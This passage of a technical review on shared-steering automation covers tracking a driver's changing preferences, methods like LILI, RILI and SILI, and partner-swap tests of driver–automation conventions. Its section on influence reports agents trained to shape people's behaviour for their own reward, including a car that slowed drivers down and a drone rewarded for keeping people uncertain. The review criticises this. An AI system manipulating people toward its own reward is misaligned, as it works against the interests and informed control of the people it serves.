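| Needs | A few recent encounters | Many encounters, mostly simulated | A good solution that the driver will stay with |
| Goes wrong when | Each update makes the driver change again | The driver starts reacting differently | The driver had a good reason to switch |

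Tracking is the best starting point for most designs because it needs the least data and an engineer can easily check it. Prediction is worth the trouble only if the driver's changes depend on what the automation does.

### Forgetting old drives

Suppose the automation keeps an estimate of the driver's weight on the right-hand path and gets one noisy observation of it per drive. After each drive, it closes a fraction α of the gap:

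new estimate = old estimate + α·(observation − old estimate)

If the driver's weight has long been 0.8 and then drops to 0.2, the estimate starts 0.6 too high, and each drive multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − α. Noise in the observations keeps the estimate moving even after it has caught up. If the noise is independent from drive to drive, the estimate's variance settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single observation.

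| α | Drives until the estimate is within 0.1, ignoring noise | Remaining variance, compared with a single observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% |

A high α makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. Suppose each observation is randomly either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Even if the driver never changes, the estimate is off by more than 0.1 half the time with α = 0.5, but only about 3% of the time with α = 0.1. A high α also gives a single drive too much influence. If a friend with a weight of 0.2 borrows the car once, an estimate of 0.8 falls to 0.5 with α = 0.5 and to 0.74 with α = 0.1.

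Either rate is far better than a plain average of all drives. If the driver had kept the old preference for 100 drives, a plain average would take another 500 drives to come within 0.1 of the new preference.

Gradual forgetting causes another problem in steering, because an estimate that moves smoothly from 0.8 to 0.2 has to pass through 0.5. With α = 0.1, it stays within 0.05 of 0.5 from the sixth drive to the eighth. Under Izadi and Ghasemi's cost function, automation that weights the two paths equally steers toward the middle, where the obstacle is. The automation should therefore use the estimate to choose a side rather than to blend the two paths, and should hold the wheel softly while the estimate is close to 0.5.

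*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same updating rule to estimate how often a partner cooperates. In its game, both players do best when they both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. A learner that adapts too fast mistakes its partner's random experiments for a change in strategy. It then stops cooperating, and ordinary learning never leads it to cooperate again.

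Their remedy makes the learner change its behaviour less when the partner is unpredictable. It divides each change by 1 + k·p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the partner cooperates and k sets how cautious the learner is. In simulated games, this kept cooperation near 100% under noise that made other methods fail. But p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, and the estimate also passes through 0.5 when a partner really switches strategy. The remedy therefore slows the learner's adaptation in the middle of a real change.

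### Spotting a switch

Some drivers switch between a few familiar styles instead of changing gradually. For them, the automation can keep several models and infer which one currently applies.

Ordinary probability updating tracks a changing driver badly because its estimates become too certain. Suppose there are two types of driver, one who passes on the right 90% of the time and one who passes on the left 90% of the time. If the automation starts at even odds, then after ten right-hand passes the odds that the driver favours the right are about 3.5 billion to one. If the driver then switches, it takes ten left-hand passes to bring the odds back to even.

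*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) avoids this with a method called fixed-share. After each update, the agent takes a small share of the total probability and spreads it over all the models, so no model's probability falls close to zero. If the automation in the example spreads 5% after every obstacle, two left-hand passes are enough to raise the probability that the driver now favours the left to about 70%.

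The method allows several switches within one episode, or round of play. It also guarantees that, with a partner unlike any in training, the agent does no worse than if it had responded as well as possible to the most similar training partner. This guarantee is weak if even that training partner was very different.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested fixed-share in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals in a shared kitchen. Halfway through an episode, the researchers replaced the partner with one that followed a different strategy. An agent without fixed-share kept identifying its new partner as the old one, and its reward fell. The partners in this test were programs, although people played with the agent in other tests.

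*CooT* (2025) used the same game to measure how fast an agent recovers from a sudden change of partner. The agent is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and takes a record of recent episodes as input. It needed 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to score as well as it normally did with the new partner. These partners were programs too. An episode contains many actions, so the result can't be converted directly into a number of obstacles.

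A driver who changes sides may still want the same distance from the obstacle and the same gentle steering, so the automation shouldn't discard everything it has learned. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a robot that helps a person cook. The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether each still fits a known recipe. If none does, it infers that the person has changed their mind and drops the most specialised past actions until the rest fit a single recipe.

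In simulation, the researchers tested all 870 ways of switching from one of 30 recipes to another. After a switch, their method settled on the right recipe sooner than three other methods did. The simulated cooks switched only once per session. The only test with a person was a demonstration in which one of the researchers switched from a smoothie to a parfait.

Sorting old evidence by whether it still applies would suit steering well, but the program is too slow. It takes two to five seconds to choose each action, and the Michigan drivers saw obstacles only about four seconds ahead.

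### Predicting how the driver will react

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, model the partner's behaviour as the result of a hidden strategy, written z. The strategy stays the same during one interaction, such as one approach to an obstacle, and may change before the next. How it changes depends on the old strategy and on what happened:

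next strategy ~ f(current strategy, record of the interaction)

The symbol ~ means that chance may play a part. For a driver, the strategy z might be "go right with a loose grip", and f might include a tendency to grip harder after the automation has resisted. The automation observes neither z nor f.

Their method is called LILI, short for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. It works like this:

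1. After each interaction, a neural network called the encoder turns the record of situations, actions and rewards into eight numbers. These are its prediction of the partner's next strategy.
2. In the next interaction, the agent chooses its actions from the current situation and those eight numbers.
3. A second network, the decoder, uses the numbers to reconstruct what happened in that interaction. Nobody tells the agent the partner's true strategy, so the errors in this reconstruction serve to train the encoder.
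4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's actions to increase its reward over many interactions.

The last step leads the agent to influence its partner, because its current actions affect the strategy it will face later. Xie and colleagues also tested a version that maximises reward only in the current interaction. This version still predicts the partner's strategy, but influencing the partner's future behaviour doesn't increase the reward it maximises.

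One simulated game shows the difference. The agent chased a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one way if the agent had finished inside the circle and the other way if outside. The version without influence learned to reach the target wherever it went. The full version deliberately stopped short or went too far, which kept the target close to the agent's starting point and reduced the distance the agent had to travel.

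Two robot arms then played air hockey. One arm shot the puck, always aiming away from where the other had last blocked. A defender that moved at random blocked 18% of shots. A defender trained with ordinary reinforcement learning guarded half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%. The defender also got a bonus for blocks on the left. The full version of LILI drew 41% of shots to that side, whereas shots against the version without influence were evenly spread.

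A human expert then took 40 shots at each of two defenders, also aiming away from the last block. The defender trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked 18 shots, and the one trained with LILI without influence blocked 29. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the shots were independent, but one person took them all, following a known rule.

The full version was too brittle to play against people. It had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed more often when a person's shot was slightly off. The researchers had planned a study with at least ten people, but pandemic restrictions on their laboratory left time only for a small pilot. The experiment therefore supports predicting a person's next move but not influencing it.

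LILI also learned to overtake a simulated driver who moved into whichever lane the agent had last used for passing. Influencing the driver gave no advantage in this task, because every lane was equally useful to the agent.

### Drivers who react in different ways

LILI assumes that the rule f stays the same. But one driver may respond to resistance by gripping harder and another by letting go, and the same driver may do one in January and the other in June. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, extend the method to partners like these. (The name stands for Robustly Influencing Latent Intent.)

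RILI's encoder reads the last four interactions instead of one. The automation needs to see several clashes and what followed them to infer whether a driver tends to give way or hold firm. The agent trained with three simulated partners who reacted differently, and after each interaction there was a 1% chance that the partner would change without notice. In chasing, driving and reaching tasks, RILI did better on average across the three partners than LILI and other learning methods.

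To adapt to a new partner, RILI keeps its learned ways of acting and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It takes 10 to 80 varied action sequences from its experience with earlier partners, predicts the reward each would earn with the new partner, and carries out the one with the highest prediction. As with Shih and colleagues' partner modules, the agent doesn't have to relearn the task. Retraining everything could take thousands of interactions. But the agent can only reuse behaviour it already has, so if no earlier partner called for a sharp swerve to the left, it may not have one to choose.

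Parekh and colleagues tested this with 18 people who built towers from four coloured blocks. In each of 35 rounds, a robot arm pushed the blocks to different distances and the person stacked them. The robot's goal was a particular tower, but the person wasn't told which one, so the robot could get that tower only by learning how the person responded to the spacing. About half the people worked with RILI and the rest with an older method, SILI. RILI's rewards rose and settled at a higher level, while SILI's kept fluctuating.

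But the researchers had told people how to build. A third built from the top down, a third from the middle out and a third from the ends in, which the robot had not seen in training. The study therefore tested whether the robot could work with different people, but not whether it could follow one person whose strategy changed. It also had only about three people per combination of method and building rule. The statistical test treated the last five towers from each person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

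*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), a longer paper on RILI, adds a study in which people played tag with the robot.

### Getting the partner to settle

A partner who has many strategies and switches often is hard to predict. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, propose making the partner easier to predict. Their example is a volleyball team in which both players hesitate over a ball that falls between them. If one clearly steps back, the other knows to take it, and will probably take the next one too.

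Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), uses LILI's encoder and decoder but changes the reward:

total reward = (1 − β)·task reward + β·stability reward

In the version that worked best, the stability reward is 0 if the partner's inferred strategy is the same as last time and −1 if it has changed. The weight β sets how much this reward counts relative to the task reward. The agent is rewarded only for the task when β = 0 and only for stability when β = 1. In one of the simulated games, the best results came with β between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent never learned to keep its partner's strategy stable at lower values, and it neglected the task at higher ones.

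Settling the partner costs nothing in the long run if the partner can settle on some strategy z* for which

V(z*) ≥ V(z) for every other strategy z

Here V is the most task reward the agent can earn against that strategy. The strategy that lasts must allow the agent to earn at least as much task reward as any strategy the partner gives up.

Steering can easily break this condition. Suppose a driver always takes the side with more room, which is on the left at half the obstacles. The task reward is 0 for passing on the roomier side and −1 for passing on the narrower side. If the automation follows the driver, its average task reward is 0, but the side changes at half the obstacles, so its average stability reward is −0.5. If it gets the driver to always go right, its average task reward is −0.5 and its average stability reward is 0. The total is −0.5β for following the driver and −0.5(1 −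 β) for keeping the driver on the right.

Once β exceeds 0.5, the automation therefore does better by keeping the driver on the right even when the left has more room. This problem arises because the encoder treats the side as the strategy. If it had learned "take the roomier side" as a single strategy, the driver would already count as stable.

SILI's driving test was a simulated three-lane road with a hazard in the middle lane. A fast car had to pass a slower one, and both had to leave that lane. If the fast car moved left early, the slow car went right at the next encounter. Otherwise, the slow car cut into the lane where the fast one had last passed. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision, by always moving left early. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a convention that faster cars pass on the left, but SILI only discovered this convention, because they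 had programmed the slow car to respond that way.

| | Driving test | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| LILI | Simulated drivers only | One air hockey expert, against the version without influence (the full version was too brittle) |
| SILI | Simulated drivers only | None in its own paper, about nine tower builders in the RILI study |
| RILI | Simulated drivers only | About nine tower builders, plus the longer paper's studies |

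There is no direct evidence that these methods work on a shared steering wheel. In the simulated driving tests, the agent controlled one car and its partner controlled another, so neither could feel what the other was doing.

### When the driver changes mid-manoeuvre

LILI and RILI assume that the partner's strategy stays fixed within an interaction. This is reasonable in air hockey, where the striker can't change the shot after hitting the puck, but a driver can reconsider throughout the approach to an obstacle.

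Suppose a driver starts to pass a van on the right, then sees a child there and turns left. Automation built like LILI predicts the driver's strategy before the approach begins and keeps that prediction until the car has passed the van. It still detects the change in the car's position, but it steers against the turn because its prediction is still that the driver will pass on the right.

The forgetting rule shows how fast a prediction would have to change. If the automation updates its estimate of the driver's side every tenth of a second, the estimate takes 1.8 seconds to come within 0.1 of the new value when α = 0.1. A car in the Michigan simulator travelled 18 metres in that time. With α = 0.5 it takes 0.3 seconds, or 3 metres, but the automation can then mistake a brief tug on the wheel for a change of plan.

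SILI dropped the assumption in one simulated game, where a speaker could change the meaning of its messages partway through an interaction. It learned to go near the speaker, which kept the meanings fixed, and outperformed the other methods. However, the researchers told the agent whenever the speaker's strategy changed. Steering automation would have to detect changes in the driver's strategy from torque and steering.

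*When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) studies a task closer to shared steering, because the partners are physically connected. One agent hands an object to another, which involves who carries the weight and when the giver lets go, and the partner's behaviour changes during the handover. The method adds a hidden delay to the start of training handovers so that the agents don't come to depend on each other's exact timing. A driver's timing also varies, so it may be worth training steering automation with simulated drivers who start to turn at different moments.

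Izadi and Ghasemi's controller has the opposite weakness to LILI's: it adjusts during an approach but retains nothing from earlier obstacles. Steering automation could combine both timescales. It would start with a guess about the side from a slow estimate, updated between drives, then replace that guess during the approach with a fast estimate based on the driver's torque. While the two estimates differ, the automation should hold the wheel softly unless the driver's course leads to a collision. None of these studies tested this combination.

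### Should a car shape its driver's habits?

The automation in the opening example got the driver to go left by continuing to go left itself. If it considers only its own costs, it will never switch, because going left together has a cost of 0 for the automation and 1 for the driver at every obstacle. Methods like LILI and SILI can learn such behaviour without anyone intending it.

One argument for influencing the driver is that a car can't avoid it. Even guidance that never adapted made Melman and colleagues' drivers go faster, so a designer who ignores influence will still have some, unintentionally. Some influence is clearly good, as when their fading guidance discouraged speeding. A driver and car can also agree sooner when one of them keeps the same strategy, and a driver may prefer a predictable car to one that changes its behaviour after every drive.

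The main objection is that the agent's reward defines what counts as success. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as behaviour that changes what a person does and increases the robot's reward. This definition doesn't require the person to benefit. In the paper's driving studies, the person earned points for making progress along the road, while the autonomous car earned reward for slowing the person down.

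They first tested whether an autonomous car's influence on people lasts. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield to the car or pass it, and ten more drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator. Everyone met the car 36 times, on a motorway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car was programmed as if people would always respond in the same way. At first they often yielded, but by the end the online group passed more often and the simulator drivers got further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised without the autonomous car until they scored like experts, so ordinary practice probably doesn't explain the change.

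Sagheb and colleagues then gave the car a model of the driver with one more level than LILI's. The driver still has a hidden strategy, such as driving defensively, and rules for changing it, such as slowing down when the car merges. But now the rules can change too, as when a driver who is tired of being cut off starts to accelerate instead. The car keeps a range of beliefs about both the strategy and the rules, and accounts for future encounters when it plans.

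Twenty people drove alongside the original car, a copy that added random noise to its movements, and the new version, meeting each 60 times. The new version kept its influence, and people made less progress with it than with either of the others. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but on the motorway it had about as many as the noisy version.

But drivers found the new car harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. The researchers think predictability lets people plan around a car's attempts to influence them. In an experiment with a drone, they explicitly rewarded the drone for keeping people uncertain about its aims, and it randomly switched between yielding early and yielding late. The 11 participants gave way to it more consistently than to a predictable drone.

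That would be a bad tradeoff on a shared steering wheel. A driver who can't predict what the automation will do has no convention with it and has merely got into the habit of giving way. The driver also remains legally responsible for the car, so they should be able to anticipate what the motor will do.

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent should judge its influence by the behavior the other learner eventually settles into, not by the next few changes. Steering automation that looks only ten obstacles ahead might get its way at those ten by stiffening its control of the wheel, but teach the driver to grip harder for years. In simulated games, agents that considered the long-term outcome did better than short-sighted ones. Nobody knows what behavior a real driver will settle into, though, so a designer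 can't easily calculate the right target.

*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) describes a robot that keeps a set of acceptable actions at each step instead of a single plan, so it can usually go along with what the person does. The robot tells the person when their actions would prevent it from completing its task. The designer sets how often it gives this feedback, but it always warns about unsafe actions.

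Steering automation could follow the same principle by adapting to harmless preferences, such as which side of a van to pass when both are clear, and openly guiding the driver on safety, such as speed or distance from cyclists. If it needs the driver to settle on one side, it can show its planned side early on the display and with a light pull on the wheel, then follow if the driver steers the other way. Its reward should count the driver's costs as much as its own. In the opening example, that makes left and right equally good for the pair as a whole, so the automation loses nothing by letting the driver choose.

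## Testing whether a convention has formed and whether it helps

Suppose a driver and an automation pull against each other at ten of twenty obstacles in their first session, but at only four of twenty in their fourth. They may have formed a convention, but the driver may simply have got better at the course, or the automation may have begun to give way. An evaluator can separate these explanations by pairing the driver with a different automation.

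### The partner-swap test

Psychologists have run this kind of test on language. In *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*, Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2020) put 92 people into groups of four. In each pair, one person described an abstract shape in a chat window and the other tried to pick it out from four. People switched partners after every 16 rounds until they had played with all three others in their group.

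Within each pair, listeners made fewer mistakes over time and descriptions got shorter. When partners changed, accuracy dropped and descriptions got longer, then both recovered. Practice with the shapes can't explain the drop, because people kept that practice when they changed partners. They also did better in their first rounds with each successive partner, so some of what they had learned carried over. The clearest drop should therefore come at a driver's first swap.

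*From partners to populations* (2021) describes the classic version, in which the speaker stays and a newcomer replaces the listener after six rounds. In a steering test, the replacement automation should have had as much training as the original, so that inexperience can't explain the result.

The test would work like this:

1. Each driver first drives alone, so that the evaluator knows which side they naturally take.
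2. Each driver then has several sessions with an automation that learns from them. The obstacles leave equal room on both sides.
3. A random half of the drivers get an automation trained with someone else. The others keep theirs but have the same break and hear the same instructions.
4. Everyone drives for at least three more sessions.

The table gives invented results, as the average number of conflicts per 20 obstacles.

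| | Session 1 | Session 4 | Session 5 (after the swap) | Session 6 | Session 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who kept their automation | 10 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Drivers who got another automation | 10 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The swap adds five conflicts, and the new pairs then recover. If the drivers had only practised, both groups would have had about four conflicts in session 5. The same would be true if every automation had gradually softened, because the replacement would be soft too. The evaluator can rule out softening by keeping the stiffness constant.

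Swapping automations between drivers at random is a weak test when most pairs have settled on the same side. If 75% of pairs pass on the right, a random swap produces a mismatch only 37.5% of the time, and the average increase in conflicts shrinks from five to about two. It is better to give most of the swapped drivers an automation that has learned the opposite side. A few should get another driver's automation that has learned the same side as their own. If conflicts also rise for these few, the cause is something other than the choice of side.

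An automation that silently copies its driver would also produce a rise and a recovery. To detect this, the evaluator can ask drivers before the swap which side of an obstacle the automation will take, using obstacles they would pass on the other side if they were driving alone. Correct answers show that drivers have learned what to expect from the automation. The evaluator can also stop some of the replacement automations from learning, so that any recovery has to come from the driver.

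It also matters who adopts whose solution. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people often proposed conventions that their AI partner did not adopt. The same could happen to a driver whose automation learns slowly.

In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) had 151 pairs describe ten shapes. Five shapes came back in every block, while the other five were each the target only once. Accuracy and speed improved much more for the repeated shapes, so general practice was not the main reason for the improvement. A steering test could likewise mix familiar obstacles with new ones. The new obstacles should look quite different from the familiar ones, because partners' descriptions also became more alike for shapes they had never discussed but that resembled ones they had.

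*Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* reports on physically coupled people who had to follow a wire without touching it. Pairs with unequal skill or different dominant hands did worse. An evaluator should therefore match each swapped driver with automation trained by someone of similar skill. Otherwise, the rise in conflicts may be due to the difference in skill.

### How many drivers and sessions

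The number of drivers depends on how much their results vary. For each driver, subtract the conflicts in session 4 from those in session 5. Let s be the standard deviation of this change within a group, and d the smallest difference between the groups' average changes that the evaluator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, each group needs about

15.7·(s/d)² drivers

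A pilot study has to supply s. The table assumes that it is 4.

| Difference to detect (conflicts per 20 obstacles) | Drivers in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 2 | 63 |

A few extra drivers should allow for dropouts. Adding obstacles doesn't replace adding drivers, because 20 obstacles from one person are not 20 independent results, but it does reduce chance variation. In this example, doubling the obstacles to 40 per session would lower the number of drivers needed from 28 to about 21. But drivers may adjust within a few obstacles of the swap, and averaging over a long session would then hide the rise, so the evaluator should also compare the first five obstacles separately.

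There should be enough sessions before the swap for conflicts to level off, and a pilot study can help predict how many that takes. Some of De Vicariis and colleagues' pairs hadn't settled after 204 movements, the equivalent of ten sessions. The evaluator should fix the number of sessions in advance and keep unsettled pairs in the analysis, since leaving them out would make conventions look more common than they are.

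### What counts as a conflict

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have used at least three definitions of steering conflict. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, counted a conflict whenever the driver's and the controller's torques pointed in opposite directions. Ghys also required the driver's torque to exceed a tenth of the automation's maximum, so that the driver could feel the opposition. George and colleagues counted only torques above 0.2 Nm and multiplied the two torques, so harder pulling gave a higher score.

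The table applies these rules to three invented moments, for an automation with a maximum torque of 1 Nm.

| Driver's torque | Automation's torque | Opposite directions | Above a tenth of the maximum | Above 0.2 Nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 Nm right | 0.30 Nm left | Conflict | No conflict | No conflict |
| 0.15 Nm right | 0.60 Nm left | Conflict | Conflict | No conflict |
| 0.50 Nm right | 0.50 Nm left | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |

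The same drive therefore contains three conflicts, two or one, depending on the rule. Counting events is also a problem because one long, hard pull counts once, while a pull that fluctuates around the threshold can count a dozen times. An evaluator should choose the rule before collecting data, report both the number and the duration of conflicts, and check whether the result holds at a different threshold.

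A sensible rule can still flag conflicts that drivers don't mind. In right-hand curves, Ghys's drivers with the most common style had a lot of conflict with the guidance along their own group's path. Yet they applied little torque and gave that guidance some of their highest ratings. Ghys suspects that the motor turned the wheel slightly more than the drivers needed and that they held it back almost without noticing. Ghys tried two other definitions of conflict, including one with a higher threshold for the driver's torque, but neither removed the problem.

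Drivers may even value some conflict. Under haptic shared control, drivers in George and colleagues' study tended to feel more in control in runs with more conflict, although they also felt less understood by the car. The link between conflict and feeling in control came from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. It is plausible, however, because a driver who overpowers the motor learns that they can override it.

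### Low torque without agreement

When the steering wheel is at rest, a differential torque close to zero can mean that the driver's and automation's intents match, that the driver's stiffness is close to zero, or that the automation's stiffness is close to zero.

| Why the torque is low | How to check |
|---|---|
| Driver and automation want the same path | Compare the automation's planned path with the path the driver takes alone |
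| The driver has let go or stopped steering | Measure grip, or apply a small test torque |
| The automation has yielded | Read its stiffness from the log |

Suppose the driver and the automation each have a stiffness of 3 Nm per radian. An extra test torque of 0.3 Nm from the motor then turns the wheel by 2.9°, or by 5.7° if the driver has let go. The test should take place on a clear, straight road, and a designer would have to check that drivers don't mistake the extra torque for a fault.

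High torque is also ambiguous. The review *Social Cognition for Human-Robot Symbiosis* describes an experiment in which physically linked pairs finished a task faster than individuals did, even though they pulled hard against each other and many participants thought their partner was getting in the way.

### Collisions, effort, workload and acceptance

Collisions are the most important outcome but are usually too rare to compare. The 27-person study of grip and impedance had hit rates of 1.1% and 2.2% under two of its schemes, and reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 2,100 obstacles per scheme. Clearance and time to collision provide more data because they can be measured at every obstacle. In George and colleagues' experiment, the minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer under haptic shared control than under traded control, so drivers kept a larger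 margin.

Researchers usually measure effort by the driver's torque or by steering reversals. George and colleagues counted a reversal when the wheel changed direction after turning by more than 1°. When effort falls, neither measure shows whether the driver is well supported or has stopped paying attention. Flipse's control share estimates who is doing the steering, but the estimate can be wrong when the model of the wheel is inaccurate.

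Scholtens and colleagues used driver torque to measure workload, but workload is not the same as physical effort. In Melman and colleagues' study, continuous guidance lowered the workload drivers reported but not their torque. An evaluator therefore needs to ask drivers about mental effort as well as measure their torque.

Both Ghys and Scholtens et al. measured acceptance with the Van der Laan questionnaire. Drivers give nine ratings from −2 to 2, which combine into one score for usefulness and one for satisfaction. A driver may rate an automation highly because it lets them relax too much, so the evaluation should also include a simulator test in which the automation misses an obstacle without warning.

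### The Delft comparison of two controllers

Scholtens and colleagues tested whether a newer controller could reduce conflicts. Sixteen people drove through curves in a simulator at 24 metres per second, without help and with each of two controllers. The older controller predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead and steered the car back towards the centre of the road. The newer one followed a path modelled on average human driving. It corrected departures from this path and added a separate torque that turned the wheel into the curve, even when the car was on the path.

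With the newer controller, conflicts in curves fell by a factor of 2.3. Drivers applied 3.2 times less torque than with the older controller and 2.8 times less than when driving without help. But their ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

The conflict figure comes from the rule without a threshold, so it includes opposition too weak for a driver to feel. The controllers differed in both their path and how they applied torque, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Scholtens and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the added torque, partly because the two controllers' corrective torques were similar in size. They had modelled the newer controller's path on the same sixteen people's earlier driving, so it might suit other drivers less well.

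A closer match with human driving did not always mean less conflict. The model was off by 0.17 metres in left-hand curves and only 0.04 metres in right-hand curves, yet conflicts were rarer in left-hand curves. The researchers suggest that the left-hand path let drivers start cutting the curve as they wanted to, and that they were then willing to follow the guidance.

The controllers never learned from their drivers, so the improvement came from the design and not from a convention. A partner-swap test should therefore use the same controller throughout and change only what it has learned.

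### Testing without the automation

A driver and the automation can do well together while the driver learns little. The *Cyber Racing Coach* study showed this by removing the assistance after training. Its 48 participants steered a simulated race car while the automation controlled the speed. They did eight runs without assistance, then 25 training runs and, after a ten-minute break, eight more without assistance.

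One group trained without assistance and another with full assistance. For the third group, the assistance faded as they improved. It started at 100 and changed after each run according to a score out of 100, which rewarded fast laps and staying on the track. Each point above 90 lowered the assistance by 1.5, for a drop of at most 15, and each point below 90 raised it by 0.8, for a rise of at most 25. The program then moved the result towards a planned S-shaped decline, and it switched the assistance off for the last runs.

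| | No assistance | Full assistance | Fading assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 43.5 | 39.2 | 49.6 |
| Score after training | 68.0 | 63.4 | 86.8 |
| Lap time after training (s) | 112.2 | 111.9 | 108.8 |
| Area driven outside the track (m² per completed lap) | 64.3 | 110.8 | 18.5 |

The group with full assistance scored the highest of the three by the end of training, at about 95, but the lowest once the assistance was removed. The fading group then scored significantly higher than both other groups and completed every lap.

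The fading group had also started six to ten points ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant. But it gained 37 points, well above the 24 or 25 gained by the other groups. Part of this advantage may come from familiarity with the test, because the fading group's last training runs were unassisted, like the test, while the full-assistance group suddenly had to steer a wheel that felt different. Performance after a ten-minute break is also weak evidence of what drivers would remember weeks later.

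Driving alone shows only what a driver has learned about the task. To also measure what they have learned about their automation, an evaluator can have each driver finish with three kinds of run, in varied order: alone, with automation that adapted to another driver, and with their own. If a driver scored 60, 70 and 85 respectively (invented numbers), 10 points would come from having any automation and 15 more from that particular pairing.

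To judge whether a convention helps, the evaluator should also compare it with a simple setting in which the automation follows the driver's choice of side. If that setting gives the same clearance with as little effort, learning a convention adds complexity for no benefit. If conflicts fall but clearance shrinks, the driver and automation have settled on a worse path.

### Warning signs in use

After the car is on the road, the automation's logs can show that a convention is failing or has become unsafe.

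| Warning sign | What the logs contain | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating roles | Driver and automation keep swapping sides without matching | Keep the automation's choice steady and show it early |
| Growing driver torque | The driver pulls harder each week at similar obstacles | Soften the automation and check its estimate of the driver's path |
| Vanishing driver torque | Grip weakens and the driver corrects fewer errors | Check the driver's attention before reducing any help |
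| Weights drifting towards unsafe paths | Planned clearance shrinks, or the weights on the two sides become nearly equal | Stop learning and return to the last safe settings |
| A software update | Conflicts jump straight after installation | Restore what the automation had learned, or the earlier version |
| A second driver | Conflicts jump on some trips only | Keep a separate profile for each driver |

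Some switching between sides is normal, so the evaluator should look only at obstacles with equal room on both sides. Ten such obstacles give a driver nine opportunities to change sides. If the driver had a 50% chance of changing sides each time, eight or more changes would happen about 2% of the time.

Drift is easy to miss when each step is small. If an automation's planned clearance starts at one metre and shrinks by 2 centimetres a week, it is down to 48 centimetres after half a year. A comparison with the previous week would show only a 2-centimetre change, so the automation should compare its planned clearance with a fixed minimum instead.

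A software update can have the same effect on a driver as an unannounced partner swap. Before releasing one, a manufacturer can run recorded approaches to obstacles through the old and new versions and count how often the two steer to different sides. If they differ where drivers have settled habits, the manufacturer should either keep the old side in those situations or tell drivers what will change.

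If a car keeps only one profile, lending it to someone causes problems for both drivers. The borrower gets automation trained by the owner, and the owner gets back automation that has started to learn from the borrower. The car should leave its stored profiles unchanged until it has identified who is driving.
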